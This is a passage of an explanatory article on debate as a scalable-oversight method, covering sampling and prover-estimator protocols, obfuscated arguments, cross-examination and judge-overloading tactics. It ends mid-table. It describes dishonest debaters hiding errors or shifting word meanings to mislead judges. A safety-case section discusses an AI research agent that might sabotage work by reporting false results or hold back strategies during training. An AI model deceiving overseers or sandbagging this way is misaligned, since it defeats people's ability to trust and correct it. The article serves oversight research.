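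Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, use the same condition and restore the AI system to a saved state between questions so that it can't adapt its answers. They tested the method on computations that consult an image classifier between 256 and 67 million times. The classifier guesses a handwritten digit from six visible pixels. The checker needed a median of about 76 consultations, because the number depends on the fraction of false answers rather than the size of the computation. Excluding a one-off preparation step, checking was faster than redoing the computation for computations with more than about seven million consultations. For the largest computation, it took an eighth of the time.

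Guan and colleagues chose robust computations for the test. The result shows how little work spot checks can take when a computation is robust, but not how often real arguments are robust.

### How likely is the protocol to catch a false claim?

A defender whose original answer is wrong loses a debate of d rounds with probability at least ρ^-d, or (1/ρ)^d. The proof goes through the debate one round at a time.

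Suppose the defender's answer to the current claim is wrong. If their answers to the subclaims fail either check, they lose immediately. If the answers pass, at least one must be wrong, because the agreed rule turns correct answers into a correct conclusion. Correcting all the wrong answers would therefore reverse the conclusion, so the wrong answers together form a sensitive block.

The weights in that block add up to at least 1, and the weights of all the subclaims add up to at most ρ, so the next round has at least a 1/ρ chance of starting from another wrong answer. The same argument applies in every round. The defender is therefore still wrong at the leaf, or has already lost, with probability at least (1/ρ)^d.

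With a limit of 4 and three rounds, a single debate has at least a one in 64 chance of catching a false claim. An honest defender wins every time, so developers can repeat the debate and reject the answer after one loss. About 190 runs give a 95% chance of catching a false claim. A tree with 99 subclaims under each claim and three levels has 970,299 leaves, so the judge rules on about one leaf in 5,000 across those runs. Drawing uniformly from all 99 subclaims could take about 590 runs.

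The defender may remember the earlier runs, because the bound holds for every strategy. Only the draws have to be fresh.

Rejecting an answer after one loss is safe only if the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true leaves. An honest defender would then have about an 85% chance of losing at least one of 190 runs. Developers would have to compare loss rates, which would be about 1% for an honest defender and could be as low as 2.5% for a dishonest one. If the judge also accepts 1% of false leaves, telling the two apart with 95% reliability would take about 800 runs. The theorem avoids this problem by treating human judgment as a fixed source of correct answers.

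### When every subclaim matters

For a conclusion that needs all q of its subclaims, each subclaim is a sensitive block on its own. Every weight is 1 and the sensitivity is q, so the challenger draws each subclaim with equal probability. The challenger then finds a single hidden lie in one of every q^d debates, on average. In the tree with 970,299 leaves, a 95% chance of finding the lie would take about 2.9 million debates, which is more work than checking every leaf.

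Disputing such a conclusion is much easier than defending it, because someone who claims a proof is wrong can point to one false line and accept all the others. Their conclusion depends entirely on that line, so its sensitivity is 1 and the challenger picks that line every time.

A low limit on sensitivity doesn't exclude long proofs unless the number of rounds is also limited. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe checking a proof by repeatedly dividing it into two halves, both of which must be correct. Each division has a sensitivity of 2, which is below a limit of 4. But a proof of about a million steps takes 20 divisions, so choosing a half at random each time has a 2^-20 chance, or about one in a million, of reaching a single faulty step.

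The same applies to the false claim that RSA-2048 is prime. If the defender divides the possible factors into 100 intervals, the sensitivity is 100, and the defender loses in the first round. If the defender divides them into two intervals, the argument would pass the check but need about 1,000 rounds, so a limit on rounds would rule it out.

### Could another protocol do better?

Li and colleagues proved a limit for arguments that need every leaf. It is a special case of a more general lower bound, which shows that their protocol is close to optimal for a given argument tree. The proof combines the challenger and the judge into one honest investigator, who sees the whole tree and may ask for m human judgments. Every division in the tree has a sensitivity of at least ρ, and each leaf contains a different question.

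When the conclusion is true, the investigator has some probability of asking about each leaf. Because there are many sensitive blocks of leaves and they overlap only a little, at least one block gets no more than a ρ^-d share of the questions. If the correct human judgments on that block's leaves were reversed, the conclusion would be false, but the investigator would notice only by asking about one of those leaves, which happens with probability at most m × ρ^-d.

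To be right 95% of the time in both situations, the investigator has to ask at least 0.9 × ρ^d questions. With a sensitivity of ρ = 4 and d = 3 levels, that is 58 questions. The sampling protocol uses about 190, roughly three times as many, and this ratio stays about the same as the tree gets deeper.

The bound covers the challenger's questions as well as the judge's, so it doesn't show that a person has to make 58 rulings. A challenger who could predict the judge's rulings accurately might hold the 190 debates in private and show the judge only one that the defender should have lost. This would take just as much computation, but the judge would need to rule on only one leaf.

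As in the special case, the proof assumes that the investigator can only ask for human judgments and that one answer gives no information about the others. Real judgments are more closely related. For example, someone who accepts the sampling method in one survey will probably accept it in a similar one.

A protocol that used such connections could do better than the bound. *How to Avoid Debate* gives an extreme example in which all the answers fit a low-degree polynomial, a formula simple enough that each answer constrains the rest. The checker then needs only one answer, as long as the AI system has limited computing power. Nobody has shown that human judgment fits such a formula.

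### What the sensitivity limit rules out

A defender whose argument is too sensitive loses even if the argument is entirely true. They can avoid this by finding a less sensitive argument for the same claim, if one exists. Li and colleagues consider this restriction natural, because people should distrust an argument that depends on many imprecise human judgments and fails if one of them is wrong.

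That is a good reason to distrust a literature review that rests on a majority of one. It is a weaker reason to distrust claims that something never happens. Suppose an AI system says that none of the 10,000 functions in a program leaks a password. However carefully the system wrote the functions, a single leak makes the claim false, and a dishonest system needs only one. Checking one function at random would find that leak one time in 10,000.

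Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest requiring proofs of mathematical subclaims in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Debaters would then argue only about the less precise claims. This would help with the password example if someone could state exactly what counts as a leak and prove that no function has one, but it wouldn't help with a long chain of steps that each need human judgment.

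Redundancy helps in some cases. A conclusion supported by five lines of evidence, any three of which would be enough, has a sensitivity of only 5/3. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests making computations robust by rephrasing questions or asking several people and taking the majority answer. This protects against scattered mistakes, but a defender can concentrate their lies on one function. If five people assess each of the 10,000 functions, the defender has to falsify only three of 50,000 assessments to hide one leak. The best possible sampling method finds one of those three about once in 16,700 attempts, which is less often than with one assessment per function.

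Redundancy also raises the question of whether the lines of evidence are independent. *Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) relied on independent evidence to show that suitable arguments exist for an earlier protocol. A later post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, argues that this fails when the evidence shares a source, though according to the post no specialist has checked the argument. The sampling bound doesn't need independence, because it covers every possible pattern of false answers. If 40 of the 66 studies used the same faulty survey, a draw would be more likely to find a bad study, with a probability of 61%. Independence still matters when people choose the rule, since a majority of studies that share an undetectable mistake may support a false conclusion.

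How much the restriction matters depends on how many true claims have arguments with low sensitivity, which nobody has measured. Barnes commented on Brown-Cohen and Irving's post that its stability condition excluded proofs that need every step. That condition was stricter than the sampling protocol's. The sampling protocol can admit such proofs if developers set the limits high enough, but the work required then grows as fast as the tree. Barnes thought honest debaters in her own experiments might have done better with more independent lines of evidence. But she also pointed to an AI system that learns to translate without seeing any translated text. It might identify a correct translation without having a compact argument that a person could follow.

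Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the debate safety case, proposed a way to investigate this in the same discussion. Debaters, but not the judge, would see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether it used a particular earlier theorem. A dishonest debater could present a different but correct proof, so the honest debater would have to explain why a textbook would be likely to choose one proof over another. Pfau said it was unclear what independent evidence would look like in such a debate.

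## Can the defender choose the claim instead of the challenger?

The defender can choose the claim if the challenger has first estimated the probability that each subclaim is true, and the defender scores only by correcting those estimates. A dishonest defender who could choose freely would steer the debate to a true subclaim. Under these rules that gains almost nothing, because the challenger has already rated that subclaim as probably true.

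Brown-Cohen and colleagues published this protocol, prover-estimator debate, in June 2025 and corrected it in July 2026. They call the defender the prover and the challenger the estimator. The estimator's only job is to give probabilities, so it never has to find an error.

They compare this with reviewing code. A reviewer often can't find a bug by reading, but can tell from a program's structure where bugs are likely and ask for tests there. The author then needs enough tests to show that the code probably works even if the reviewer has some doubt about each one. If the code fails in a way that neither can locate, the reviewer gives low probabilities, and the author can't show that any of them is unreasonable.

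### The rounds

The prover first answers the question yes or no, and the estimator says how probable a yes is. Each round then goes as follows.

1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover divides the claim into subclaims.
3. The estimator takes the subclaims in order, giving the probability that each is true in light of the answers so far. After each one, a trusted random draw picks an answer with that probability.
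4. The agreed rule combines the drawn answers into an answer to the current claim, which counts as 1 for yes and 0 for no. The prover gains the difference between this number and the estimator's earlier probability if the prover called the direction correctly, and otherwise loses it.
5. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

On average, the fourth step compares two of the estimator's probabilities for the same claim. Suppose the estimator assigns a claim a probability of 20%, but its probabilities for the subclaims imply a probability of 70%. A prover who said "too low" gains 0.5 on average, and one who said "too high" loses 0.5.

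The prover and the estimator play a zero-sum game. At the leaf, the judge's ruling replaces the random draw. The judge rules on evidence from a copy of the prover that hasn't seen the debate, so the prover can't adapt the evidence to the argument.

### Why the rewards grow towards the leaf

Suppose the original claim is true, the limit on sensitivity (how easily false subclaims can overturn a conclusion) is ρ = 4, and there are three divisions. A dishonest estimator gives the claim a probability of 0%, and the prover says this is too low.

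If the estimator now gives honest probabilities for the subclaims, the claim comes out true, which exposes an error of 100 percentage points. To stay consistent, the estimator has to understate the subclaims' probabilities enough to make the claim come out false. With a sensitivity of at most 4, this requires an error of at least 25 points on some subclaim, which an honest prover then picks. The estimator can do the same at each division, and the error may shrink to a quarter of its size each time.

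If the reward rate were the same in every round, the estimator would keep misreporting until the leaf, where the error is smallest. To prevent this, the rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round.

| Where the estimator's lie comes out | Smallest error by then | Reward for a 100-point error | Prover's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | 100 points | 1/64 | 1/64 |
| Second division | 25 points | 1/16 | 1/64 |
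| Third division | 6.25 points | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Judge's ruling | 1.56 points | 1 | 1/64 |

The prover can also earn a small reward at the start. A random draw picks yes or no using the estimator's first probability, and the prover receives 1/256 if the result matches the prover's answer. An honest estimator therefore loses 1/256 to an honest prover. An estimator that gives 0% avoids that loss but loses at least 1/64 later, so it does better by being honest.

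The general proof adds up the prover's rewards across all rounds. The rounds are numbered down from d to 0, round k pays at a rate of 1/ρ^k, and e_k is the estimator's error about the claim in that round. The next round starts from the subclaim with the largest error, e_(k−1). The sensitivity limit means that the subclaim probabilities can mislead the estimator about the current claim by at most ρ × e_(k−1). The prover therefore gains at least (e_k − ρ × e_(k−1))/ρ^k = e_k/ρ^k − e_(k−1)/ρ^(k−1). Adding these gains to the e_0 from the judge's ruling cancels every term except e_d/ρ^d. The opening reward averages (1 − e_d)/ρ^(d+1), so the total is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever the estimator does.

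### One hidden falsehood among ten

Suppose the prover supports a false conclusion with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for the argument to hold. Exactly one is false, but neither side knows which. A challenger who had to pick the false one would guess wrong nine times in ten.

The estimator gives the conclusion a 0% chance of being true and each of the ten subclaims a 1/10 chance of being false. Each subclaim's probability has to be conditional on the earlier draws, as with the key in one of two drawers. The first subclaim has a 1/10 chance of being false. If it is drawn as true, the second has a 1/9 chance, and if the first nine are all drawn as true, the tenth is certainly false. Every set of draws then contains exactly one false subclaim, so the conclusion always comes out false, matching the estimator's 0%, and the consistency check doesn't help the prover.

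The prover then picks a subclaim and says that the estimator's 90% is too low. The prover gains 10 points the nine times in ten that the subclaim is true and loses 90 points the other time, so its average gain is zero. If the prover hides the error again among ten smaller claims, the estimated chance that any one of them is false falls to about 1%.

A prover who secretly knew which subclaim was false could pick a true one and be right by 10 points every time. In the second round of the earlier example, that could be worth 1/160, more than the 1/256 guaranteed to an honest prover. The estimator therefore has to know roughly what the prover knows. In the forum discussion of the protocol, Irving said this should hold if the two models are similar and the estimator can see the prover's reasoning or context. He did not expect it to hold against a much stronger prover.

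### What the theorem guarantees

Completeness requires that the prover can answer every claim in the argument tree correctly and that each division has sensitivity at most ρ. When both conditions hold, an honest prover earns at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power.

To show soundness, Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for every prover, some estimator limits the prover's average payoff. The limit is the share of questions the prover answers correctly, divided by ρ^(d+1), plus a small allowance η that developers choose. In the running example, a prover who is right 90% of the time can average at most 0.9/256 + η.

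Fragility can make a true argument fail, but it can't help a false one win, because soundness doesn't depend on sensitivity. Suppose an honest prover needs all ten subclaims to be true at each of three divisions. A dishonest estimator can give the conclusion 0% while doubting each subclaim by only 10% at the first division, 1% at the second, and 0.1% at the third. The prover then receives a payoff of 1/1,000 at the leaf, about a quarter of the usual guarantee. Developers would treat such a low payoff as no answer, which makes the protocol less useful but not less safe.

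Developers can make a fragile argument more robust by taking a majority vote among several pieces of evidence, but safety then depends on the pieces being independent, which the protocol does not check.

### The estimator's computing cost

The theorem models the estimator as a circuit that can query the prover at each gate. The circuit's size is at most proportional to q × 2^(3q) × n × d²/η², where n is the length of the question. The exponential factor appears because the estimator stores a probability for every combination of answers, and ten subclaims have 1,024 combinations.

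| Subclaims per claim (q) | 2^(3q) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 512 |
| 10 | About 1 billion |
| 99 | A 90-digit number |

This bound is therefore far from practical for the literature review with 99 studies, although random sampling handles that review easily. A real estimator might be able to use shortcuts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) lists as an open problem whether any factor in the estimator's complexity can be removed.

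The proof constructs the estimator by correcting it repeatedly. The procedure starts with a rough set of probabilities and looks for a test, built from the prover's own abilities, that can tell those probabilities from the true answers. It adjusts the probabilities until that test no longer works, then looks for another. After a limited number of corrections, no such test remains, which keeps the circuit small. But nobody can run this procedure, because every correction uses the true answers. The proof shows that a suitable estimator exists, and training would have to find it.

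### Training on a margin of 1/256

The judge's ruling alone can change the payoff by almost a full point in either direction. By comparison, an honest prover's guarantee is only 1/256, and a prover who is wrong on one question in ten may lose only 1/2,560 on average.

Suppose payoffs from single debates have a standard deviation of 0.1. Measuring a prover's average payoff with a standard error of half of 1/256 would take about 2,600 debates. Measuring the payoff lost by being wrong one time in ten with the same relative precision would take about 262,000. The allowance η must also be well below that loss. The bound on the estimator's size grows with 1/η², so setting η at 1/25,600 multiplies the bound by about 655 million.

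The guarantee weakens as debates get longer, falling to 1/262,144 with eight divisions instead of three. It still compares well with choosing subclaims uniformly at random, where the margin can be as small as 1/q^d.

Developers can also use the payoff to check whether training worked. If the estimator is strong enough, an average payoff close to 1/256 means the prover is usually right. An average well below that means the prover is often wrong or can't find arguments robust enough to win.

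### An error in the first version

The first preprint's main theorem defined stability incorrectly. Stability requires that small mistakes about subclaims can't change the conclusion much. The original definition limited the estimator's error about each subclaim *given the answers already drawn*. The corrected definition limits the estimator's overall error about each subclaim and allows for an estimator whose uncertainty about different subclaims is correlated.

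In the three-witness example, any two witnesses are enough to support the claim. Suppose the estimator may assign each witness a 10% chance of being wrong. If these errors are independent, the claim fails 2.8% of the time. But the estimator can instead assign each of the three possible pairs a 5% chance of being wrong together. Each witness still has a 10% chance of being wrong, but the claim now fails 15% of the time.

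The original definition covered the 2.8% case but not the 15% one, because it required the estimator's error about a claim to be smaller than its largest error about a subclaim. The corrected version lets errors grow by up to a factor of ρ at each level of the tree. In the 15% case, they grow from 10% to 15%, a factor of 1.5, which is the sensitivity calculated earlier for the three witnesses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that this factor and the sensitivity are always equal, and they now make the rewards grow by the same factor. The repaired theorem covers arguments in which errors accumulate, but the more they accumulate, the smaller the honest prover's guarantee.

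### Comparison with random sampling

Li and colleagues designed their October 2026 sampling protocol for the same class of arguments, and it gives stronger guarantees.

Prover-estimator debate has an average-case guarantee, which covers a distribution of questions. If a prover gives false answers to only one in 10,000 questions, its average payoff hardly changes, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a debate on one of those questions would expose the false answer. The sampling protocol has a worst-case guarantee, so a false answer to any particular question loses with probability at least 1/ρ^d, or 1/64 in the running example.

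The protocols also differ in what each side needs to know about the other. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, one player (the leader) commits to a strategy, and the other picks the best reply. The prover leads here, and an estimator that constrains one prover may fail against another. The estimator has to adapt whenever training changes the prover, so Brown-Cohen and his co-authors recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

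A dominant strategy works best whatever the other player does. In the sampling protocol, the challenger follows the same instructions against every defender. Li and his co-authors expect this to make training more stable.

| | Prover-estimator debate | Sampling protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the subclaim | The defender | The challenger, by a weighted random draw |
| What the challenger works out | Probabilities for the subclaims | How much each subclaim matters |
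| Guarantee | On average over questions | For every question |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with the defender leading | Honesty is dominant for both sides |
| Margin for ρ = 4 and d = 3 | 1/256 of a point | At least a 1/64 chance of losing |

Calculating the weights can also take a lot of computation, since a complicated rule may have up to 2^q sensitive blocks, but a majority vote needs only one division. Letting the defender choose and drawing a claim by weight both solve the problem of a challenger who can't find the error, but the weighted draw is simpler. The sampling protocol therefore looks like the better starting point for an experiment, at least where people can agree on a simple rule for combining answers.

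### Should the result change minds about obfuscated arguments?

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced prover-estimator debate in a forum post, Barnes praised the technical work but doubted that it should much change anyone's view of the obfuscated arguments problem. Pfau asked why. Perhaps Barnes had already assumed that such arguments could only stop true claims from winning, or was unimpressed by an estimator that exists only in theory.

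Barnes replied that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original report, where the task was to tell a long honest argument from an obfuscated one. In her view, a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated.

The prime-number example supports her. The estimator can stop a dishonest prover from profiting by claiming that RSA-2048 has no factors. But a proof that the primality test works may depend on every step, and a dishonest estimator can then also reduce the honest prover's payoff. The protocol replaces a wrong verdict with no verdict, which helps anyone who would otherwise train on the wrong one, but the judge still doesn't learn whether the number is prime.

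Barnes hoped for a protocol that uses what debaters know about a subject. Someone who understands the relevant mathematics can quickly see whether a lemma is right, even if a full proof would be very long. Nobody has a comparable way to tell which interval contains a factor. If a protocol could distinguish these two cases, people could trust some long and fragile arguments, because the debaters would know where to look for a mistake.

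Another commenter asked what would happen if judges had a consistent bias, such as finding negatively worded claims less believable. The prover writes the subclaims and picks one, so it can lead the debate to wherever the bias helps it. The estimator loses either way, because predicting the judge's biased rulings may contradict its own earlier probabilities, and staying consistent with them means disagreeing with the judge. Irving agreed that this was a big issue. He separated the question of whether judging every branch of the tree would give safe answers from the question of whether debate training would reproduce those answers. Biased judges can make the full tree wrong before debate begins.

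### A safety case built on the protocol

The May 2025 safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues relied on prover-estimator debate before the proof for that method had appeared. The sketch covers a hypothetical AI agent that does AI research inside a company and might sabotage the work, for instance by reporting false results. The agent runs in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours, doing what would take a person one or two weeks. It sends back something like a research paper, and the developers reset the data centre.

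The argument for safety has four steps:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers only rarely.
3. Continued training keeps errors rare while the company uses the agent.
4. The remaining errors can't cause unacceptable harm in this setting.

The debate theorem mainly supports the second step. Buhl and her co-authors imagine a process that writes out every argument and counterargument and has simulated human judges rule on every path. They assume this process would usually reach the truth, and need the theorem to show that the trained agent gives nearly the same answers. Because training only approximates the best play, small deviations must not change the result, which again requires stability. They had no evidence yet that real research questions have this stability, and left that part of the case blank.

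The first step has its own gap, because an agent might avoid trying strategies that would earn a high reward so that training never reinforces them. The sketch requires evidence that this isn't happening, but nobody yet knows how to get it reliably. One suggestion is to continue training the estimator while keeping the prover fixed. If the prover's payoff hardly falls, that is some evidence that it hasn't been holding back.

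The fourth step allows for errors that the judges' rulings can't catch. Buhl and her co-authors assume that each remaining error does as much harm as possible, and then argue that an offline agent with regular resets has few ways to do serious damage. The argument would not apply to an agent that could cause a disaster with one action. They don't claim that anyone could make a strong case of this kind with current methods.

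They also point out that the protocol doesn't stop a prover from shifting the meaning of a word between subclaims, as in the feather argument. The protocol lacks cross-examination, which guards against this in other forms of debate, and it also lacks counterarguments. UK AISI lists restoring both, without letting obfuscated arguments win again, as another open problem.

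## How can a debater avoid being pinned down?

The protocols in the last two sections treat every claim as a fixed statement with a yes-or-no answer. In a debate held in ordinary language, a dishonest debater can avoid defending a false claim by dodging questions, changing what words mean, overwhelming the judge with arguments or dragging out the debate. Researchers have designed rules against most of these tactics, but each rule has a drawback, and some make another tactic easier.

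### Dodging the question

Barnes and colleagues took many of their questions from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that need careful thought but little mathematics. In one free-form debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after the ice melted if the ice's density varied from place to place. The dishonest debater replied by asking what "the density varying" meant and whether the overall density stayed constant, then asked why the honest debater had given the same answer for two icebergs with different densities.

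The answer doesn't depend on the requested clarification, though the request sounds sensible. Floating ice pushes aside its own weight of water and melts into that same weight, so the level stays the same whatever the density. According to Barnes and her co-authors, the dishonest debater pretended not to understand in order to stall, and added the new question to gain control of the debate. A judge who doesn't know the physics can't easily tell this from honest confusion.

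The 2019 rules stopped debaters from changing the subject with a counter-question by allowing them only to concede or contest an objection. But the rules also prevented honest debaters from drawing out an opponent with a series of questions in front of the judge, which the honest debater was trying to do in the ice debate.

A debater who cannot retract a statement can still reinterpret it. Barnes and her co-authors considered several strict formats, including formal styles of argument and commitments made in advance. In all of them, the dishonest debater could often interpret a claim to suit whichever part of the argument was under attack.

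### An iceberg with two displacements

In another puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. The dishonest debater argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and pushes aside more water, so the water spills over.

Suppose the ice weighs 9 kg, so it floats when it displaces 9 litres of water. At first, 7 litres of ice and 2 litres of trapped air are below the waterline. When the air escapes, the ice sinks until 9 litres of ice are below the waterline. The ice now displaces 2 litres more than before, but the total displacement is still 9 litres, so no water spills.

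| Meaning of "the iceberg's displacement" | Does it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|
| Ice alone | Yes, from 7 to 9 litres | Not necessarily |
| Ice and trapped air | No, it stays at 9 litres | Yes |

If the honest debater attacks the premise by denying that the displacement increases, the defender says they meant the ice alone. If the honest debater attacks the inference by denying that the water would spill, the defender says they meant the ice and the air together, and an increase in that total would raise the water. The defender has a good answer to either attack, although no single meaning makes the whole argument work. Barnes and her co-authors compare this with the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a bold claim but retreats to a modest one when challenged.

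The honest debater can point out that a word's meaning has changed since the original argument. This worked only sometimes in the OpenAI debates, because the judge had to follow both meanings across two rounds. The judge also can't rule against debaters just for being ambiguous, because honest debaters have little space and are ambiguous too.

"Displacement" could also include displaced air, and "weight" could mean either the iceberg's mass times gravity or the slightly smaller force it exerts downwards, since the air holds it up a little. A sentence with five independent ambiguities, each with two meanings, would have 32 possible readings.

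### Questioning a saved copy

Asking the defender which meaning they intend doesn't help if they already know which part of the argument is under attack. Cross-examination under the 2019 rules solves this by asking a copy of the defender that doesn't know which part is under attack.

1. When a debater writes an argument, an objection or an answer, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment.
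2. Later, the opponent picks one of these statements and writes a question about it, in at most 200 characters.
3. The saved copy answers in at most 200 characters, without knowing how the debate continued.
4. The opponent may ask the question several times, perhaps ten. The judge doesn't see these exchanges.
5. The opponent may then quote a question and answer to the judge in place of an argument.

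In the iceberg debate, the honest debater asks whether "displacement" covers the ice and the air or only the ice. If the copy usually answers "only the ice", the honest debater attacks the inference, because more ice below the waterline doesn't mean more displacement in total. If it usually answers "the ice and the air", the honest debater attacks the premise, because the air escapes instead of sinking. If the answers conflict, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

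A copy might also refuse to choose, perhaps by saying that the question is badly framed. The honest debater can then rephrase the question and, if the copy still refuses, quote the refusal. A defender who wouldn't say whether a claim was true will find it hard to rely on that claim later.

Cross-examination is easy to arrange with language models. In their doubly-efficient debate paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest running several copies of the model, or asking the same model again with earlier messages removed from its context. They also use copies to make random draws that neither debater can rig. Each debater asks a fresh copy of the other for a random number between 0 and 1. Adding the two numbers and discarding any whole part gives a random result if at least one side chose honestly. *Debate is efficient with your time*, also by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, uses the term "cross-examination"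 for its circuit method, which involves no saved copies.

A dishonest questioner can also benefit from choosing which answer to quote. If an honest debater words an answer badly 5% of the time, asking ten times has a 40% chance of producing at least one bad answer. The questioner could then quote that answer to the judge and leave out the other nine.

Cross-examination can establish what a debater meant, but not what the original question meant. For their experiments, Barnes and Christiano added a "question-definer", who explained the puzzle's wording without seeing the debate or the answer. A commenter on the 2019 write-up gave a harder case, "Are viruses alive?", which may have no right answer because "alive" is vague.

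### From PSPACE to NEXP

Without cross-examination, debate can settle only questions in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with limited memory. A computer could work out who should win by trying every possible continuation of the debate in turn. It would need only enough memory for one transcript, which has to be short enough for the judge to read.

Repeatedly halving a computation can fail when its memory is too large to write out. Alice can write out a memory of 100 bits at the midpoint, but she can only vaguely describe one of 2^100 bits. This does little harm in the first round, because the midpoint that follows from the start must differ in at least one bit from the midpoint that leads to her false result. Bob asks for that bit and learns which half to attack. After more rounds, the descriptions of the start, midpoint and end of the disputed part are all vague. Alice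 then has so many possible midpoints to choose from that Bob can't find the faulty half with any practical number of questions.

With cross-examination, Bob can question copies of Alice saved at the start of the debate. He can ask for any bit of the memory at any step, and the copies don't know which half is in dispute, so their most common answers define a complete but unwritten history of the computation. Because Alice's result is wrong, the history must contain a faulty step, which Bob finds by repeatedly halving the computation. One step involves only a few bits, so the judge can read them.

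If Alice gives the same bits as her copies, the judge sees that the step is wrong. If she changes a bit, Bob asks the copies for that bit until one gives the old value, then quotes the contradiction. Each attempt has a better than even chance of success, so at least one of ten attempts will succeed more than 99.9% of the time.

This extends debate to the class NEXP. A yes-or-no question is in NEXP if every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, even if the proof is exponentially long. For example, suppose a short formula determines which of a map's 2^100 regions touch, and the question is whether three colours are enough to keep neighbouring regions different. Nobody could write out the colouring, but a challenger could ask separate copies of the defender for the colours of two neighbouring regions. A single copy could choose the second colour to fit the first, but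 separate copies can't, so they must have settled on a colouring in advance.

Complexity theorists believe that NEXP is larger than PSPACE but haven't proved it. The result also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't solve the problem of obfuscated arguments.

Bob must also be able to predict what Alice's copies will answer. Barnes and colleagues assume he can, because the debaters are copies of the same system and each knows everything the other knows. A commenter objected that two copies racing to solve different puzzles would learn little about each other's puzzle. The reply was that developers could build both debaters on one network, so that they share its internal calculations as well as what it learned in training, but that nobody yet knew whether this would work.

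### Cross-examining people

Nobody can save a copy of a person, so the OpenAI researchers designed substitutes to use in their experiments, including backtracking. The debaters first tell each other as fully as possible how they would answer questions about their claims. If an answer later surprises the questioner, the debate returns to the round where the claim first appeared, the other debater commits to an answer, and the debate continues from there. If they finish without backtracking, both could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has much the same effect as committing in advance.

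Backtracking depends on debaters acting in good faith, because a debater who is losing could repeatedly claim to be surprised. The researchers accepted this weakness in experiments with people because they were testing the incentives that AI systems would face, and those systems could use real copies of themselves.

They also proposed teams of two, which they hadn't tested in 2019. One member of each team debates while the other waits outside. Suppose Alice suspects that Bob changed his meaning to suit the debate. Bob's partner reads the debate only up to his original claim, along with any notes he has written, and answers the same question as Bob. Alice's partner then reads the whole debate and both answers, and tries to tell which came from Bob's partner. If she guesses correctly, Alice's team wins.

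Commenters found several ways to exploit this. Alice's partner has a 50% chance of being right by luck, so a team that expects to lose should demand the test even if it would lose the debate by guessing wrong. One commenter suggested asking yes-or-no questions instead and having Alice win if Bob and his partner disagree. But Alice could then ask something so obscure that two honest people would answer differently, and Bob's team could agree to always say yes.

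Barnes and Christiano's simpler 2020 rules have the debater's partner answer the cross-examination questions after seeing only the debate up to the original claim. This encourages debaters to write clear notes about what they mean, although an honest team could still look inconsistent if its notes left something out.

### A contest that may have no equilibrium

Cross-examination rewards a debater for giving answers that its own copies would also give but its opponent can't predict. This is hard when the opponent is another copy of the same system. Barnes and colleagues suspect that the resulting game has no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side would gain by changing its own, in which case training might never converge.

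They compare it with rock-paper-scissors between two teams of two. All four players are copies of one another. Teammates lose unless they play the same move, and they have no secret way to agree on one. If a team always plays rock, its opponents predict this and play paper. If the teammates each choose at random, they match only one time in three.

If all four players choose separately, this game has an equilibrium in which everyone plays at random, because nobody can do better by changing alone. But two teammates who both switched to rock would always match, and would beat opponents who were still choosing at random. Training adjusts all copies of a debater together, so an equilibrium would have to be stable against changes made by a whole team, and no pair of team strategies is.

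*The Computational Complexity of Team Zero-Sum Games* (Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues, 2026) studies games like this, in which members of a team share a goal but can't fully coordinate. It contrasts these games with two-player zero-sum games, where a classic theorem makes equilibria much easier to describe and find.

An honest debater should have less trouble than a dishonest one, because its copies can give matching answers by telling the truth. That is a reason for hope, but nobody has proved that training would make debaters honest in such a game.

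### More arguments than the judge can follow

Competitive debaters have learned to overload an opponent by making many arguments quickly. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety*, a May 2026 post by a former policy debater, describes speakers reading at about 300 words a minute to fit in as many arguments as possible. At that speed, an eight-minute speech contains about 2,400 words. David Africa, a former champion in another style of debating, commented that debaters speak very quickly or misuse phrases such as "structural reasons" because judges reward it. He had seen something similar in his own experiments with AI debate.

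A judge can also check fewer claims when there is more criticism to read. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* tested five pairings of AI debaters and judges on code and logic problems. In two of the pairings, the share of claims the judge verified fell by tens of percentage points once a critic joined the debate.

The 2019 rules prevent evasion by capping each argument at four subclaims and 250 characters, or about 45 words. A debater may raise any number of objections, but together they must fit within a separate 250-character limit.

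These limits make it harder to stop a debater from shifting the meaning of a term. The iceberg argument takes about 130 characters. Replacing "its displacement" with "the volume of ice below the waterline, not counting the air bubble" adds 50 characters, a fifth of the total allowance. If a debater uses 50 characters for the main claim and splits the rest evenly among four subclaims, each subclaim gets 50, too few to fit even the clarified phrase.

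Debaters can save space by numbering earlier statements and citing the numbers, which the judge can trust to be accurate. This prevents misquotation, but a numbered statement may still be ambiguous. Cross-examination helps more because most of the questioning happens out of the judge's sight. It still takes some of the judge's time, since a debater must show the judge any answer they want to rely on.

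### Long-shot objections and cheap concessions

A losing debater gains by raising any objection that is more likely to succeed than their current position. Suppose a dishonest debater with a 10% chance of winning raises a false objection that would fool the judge 15% of the time. The honest debater then has to accept the higher risk of losing or concede an objection they know is wrong.

The judge can't treat every concession as an admission that the objection is right, because a debater should concede whenever they are more likely to win the debate after conceding than to win a dispute about the objection. If conceding would leave them with a chance p of winning, the judge can infer from a concession only that the objection had at least a 1 − p chance of succeeding.

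| Debater's chance of winning after conceding | Objection's minimum chance of succeeding |
|---|---|
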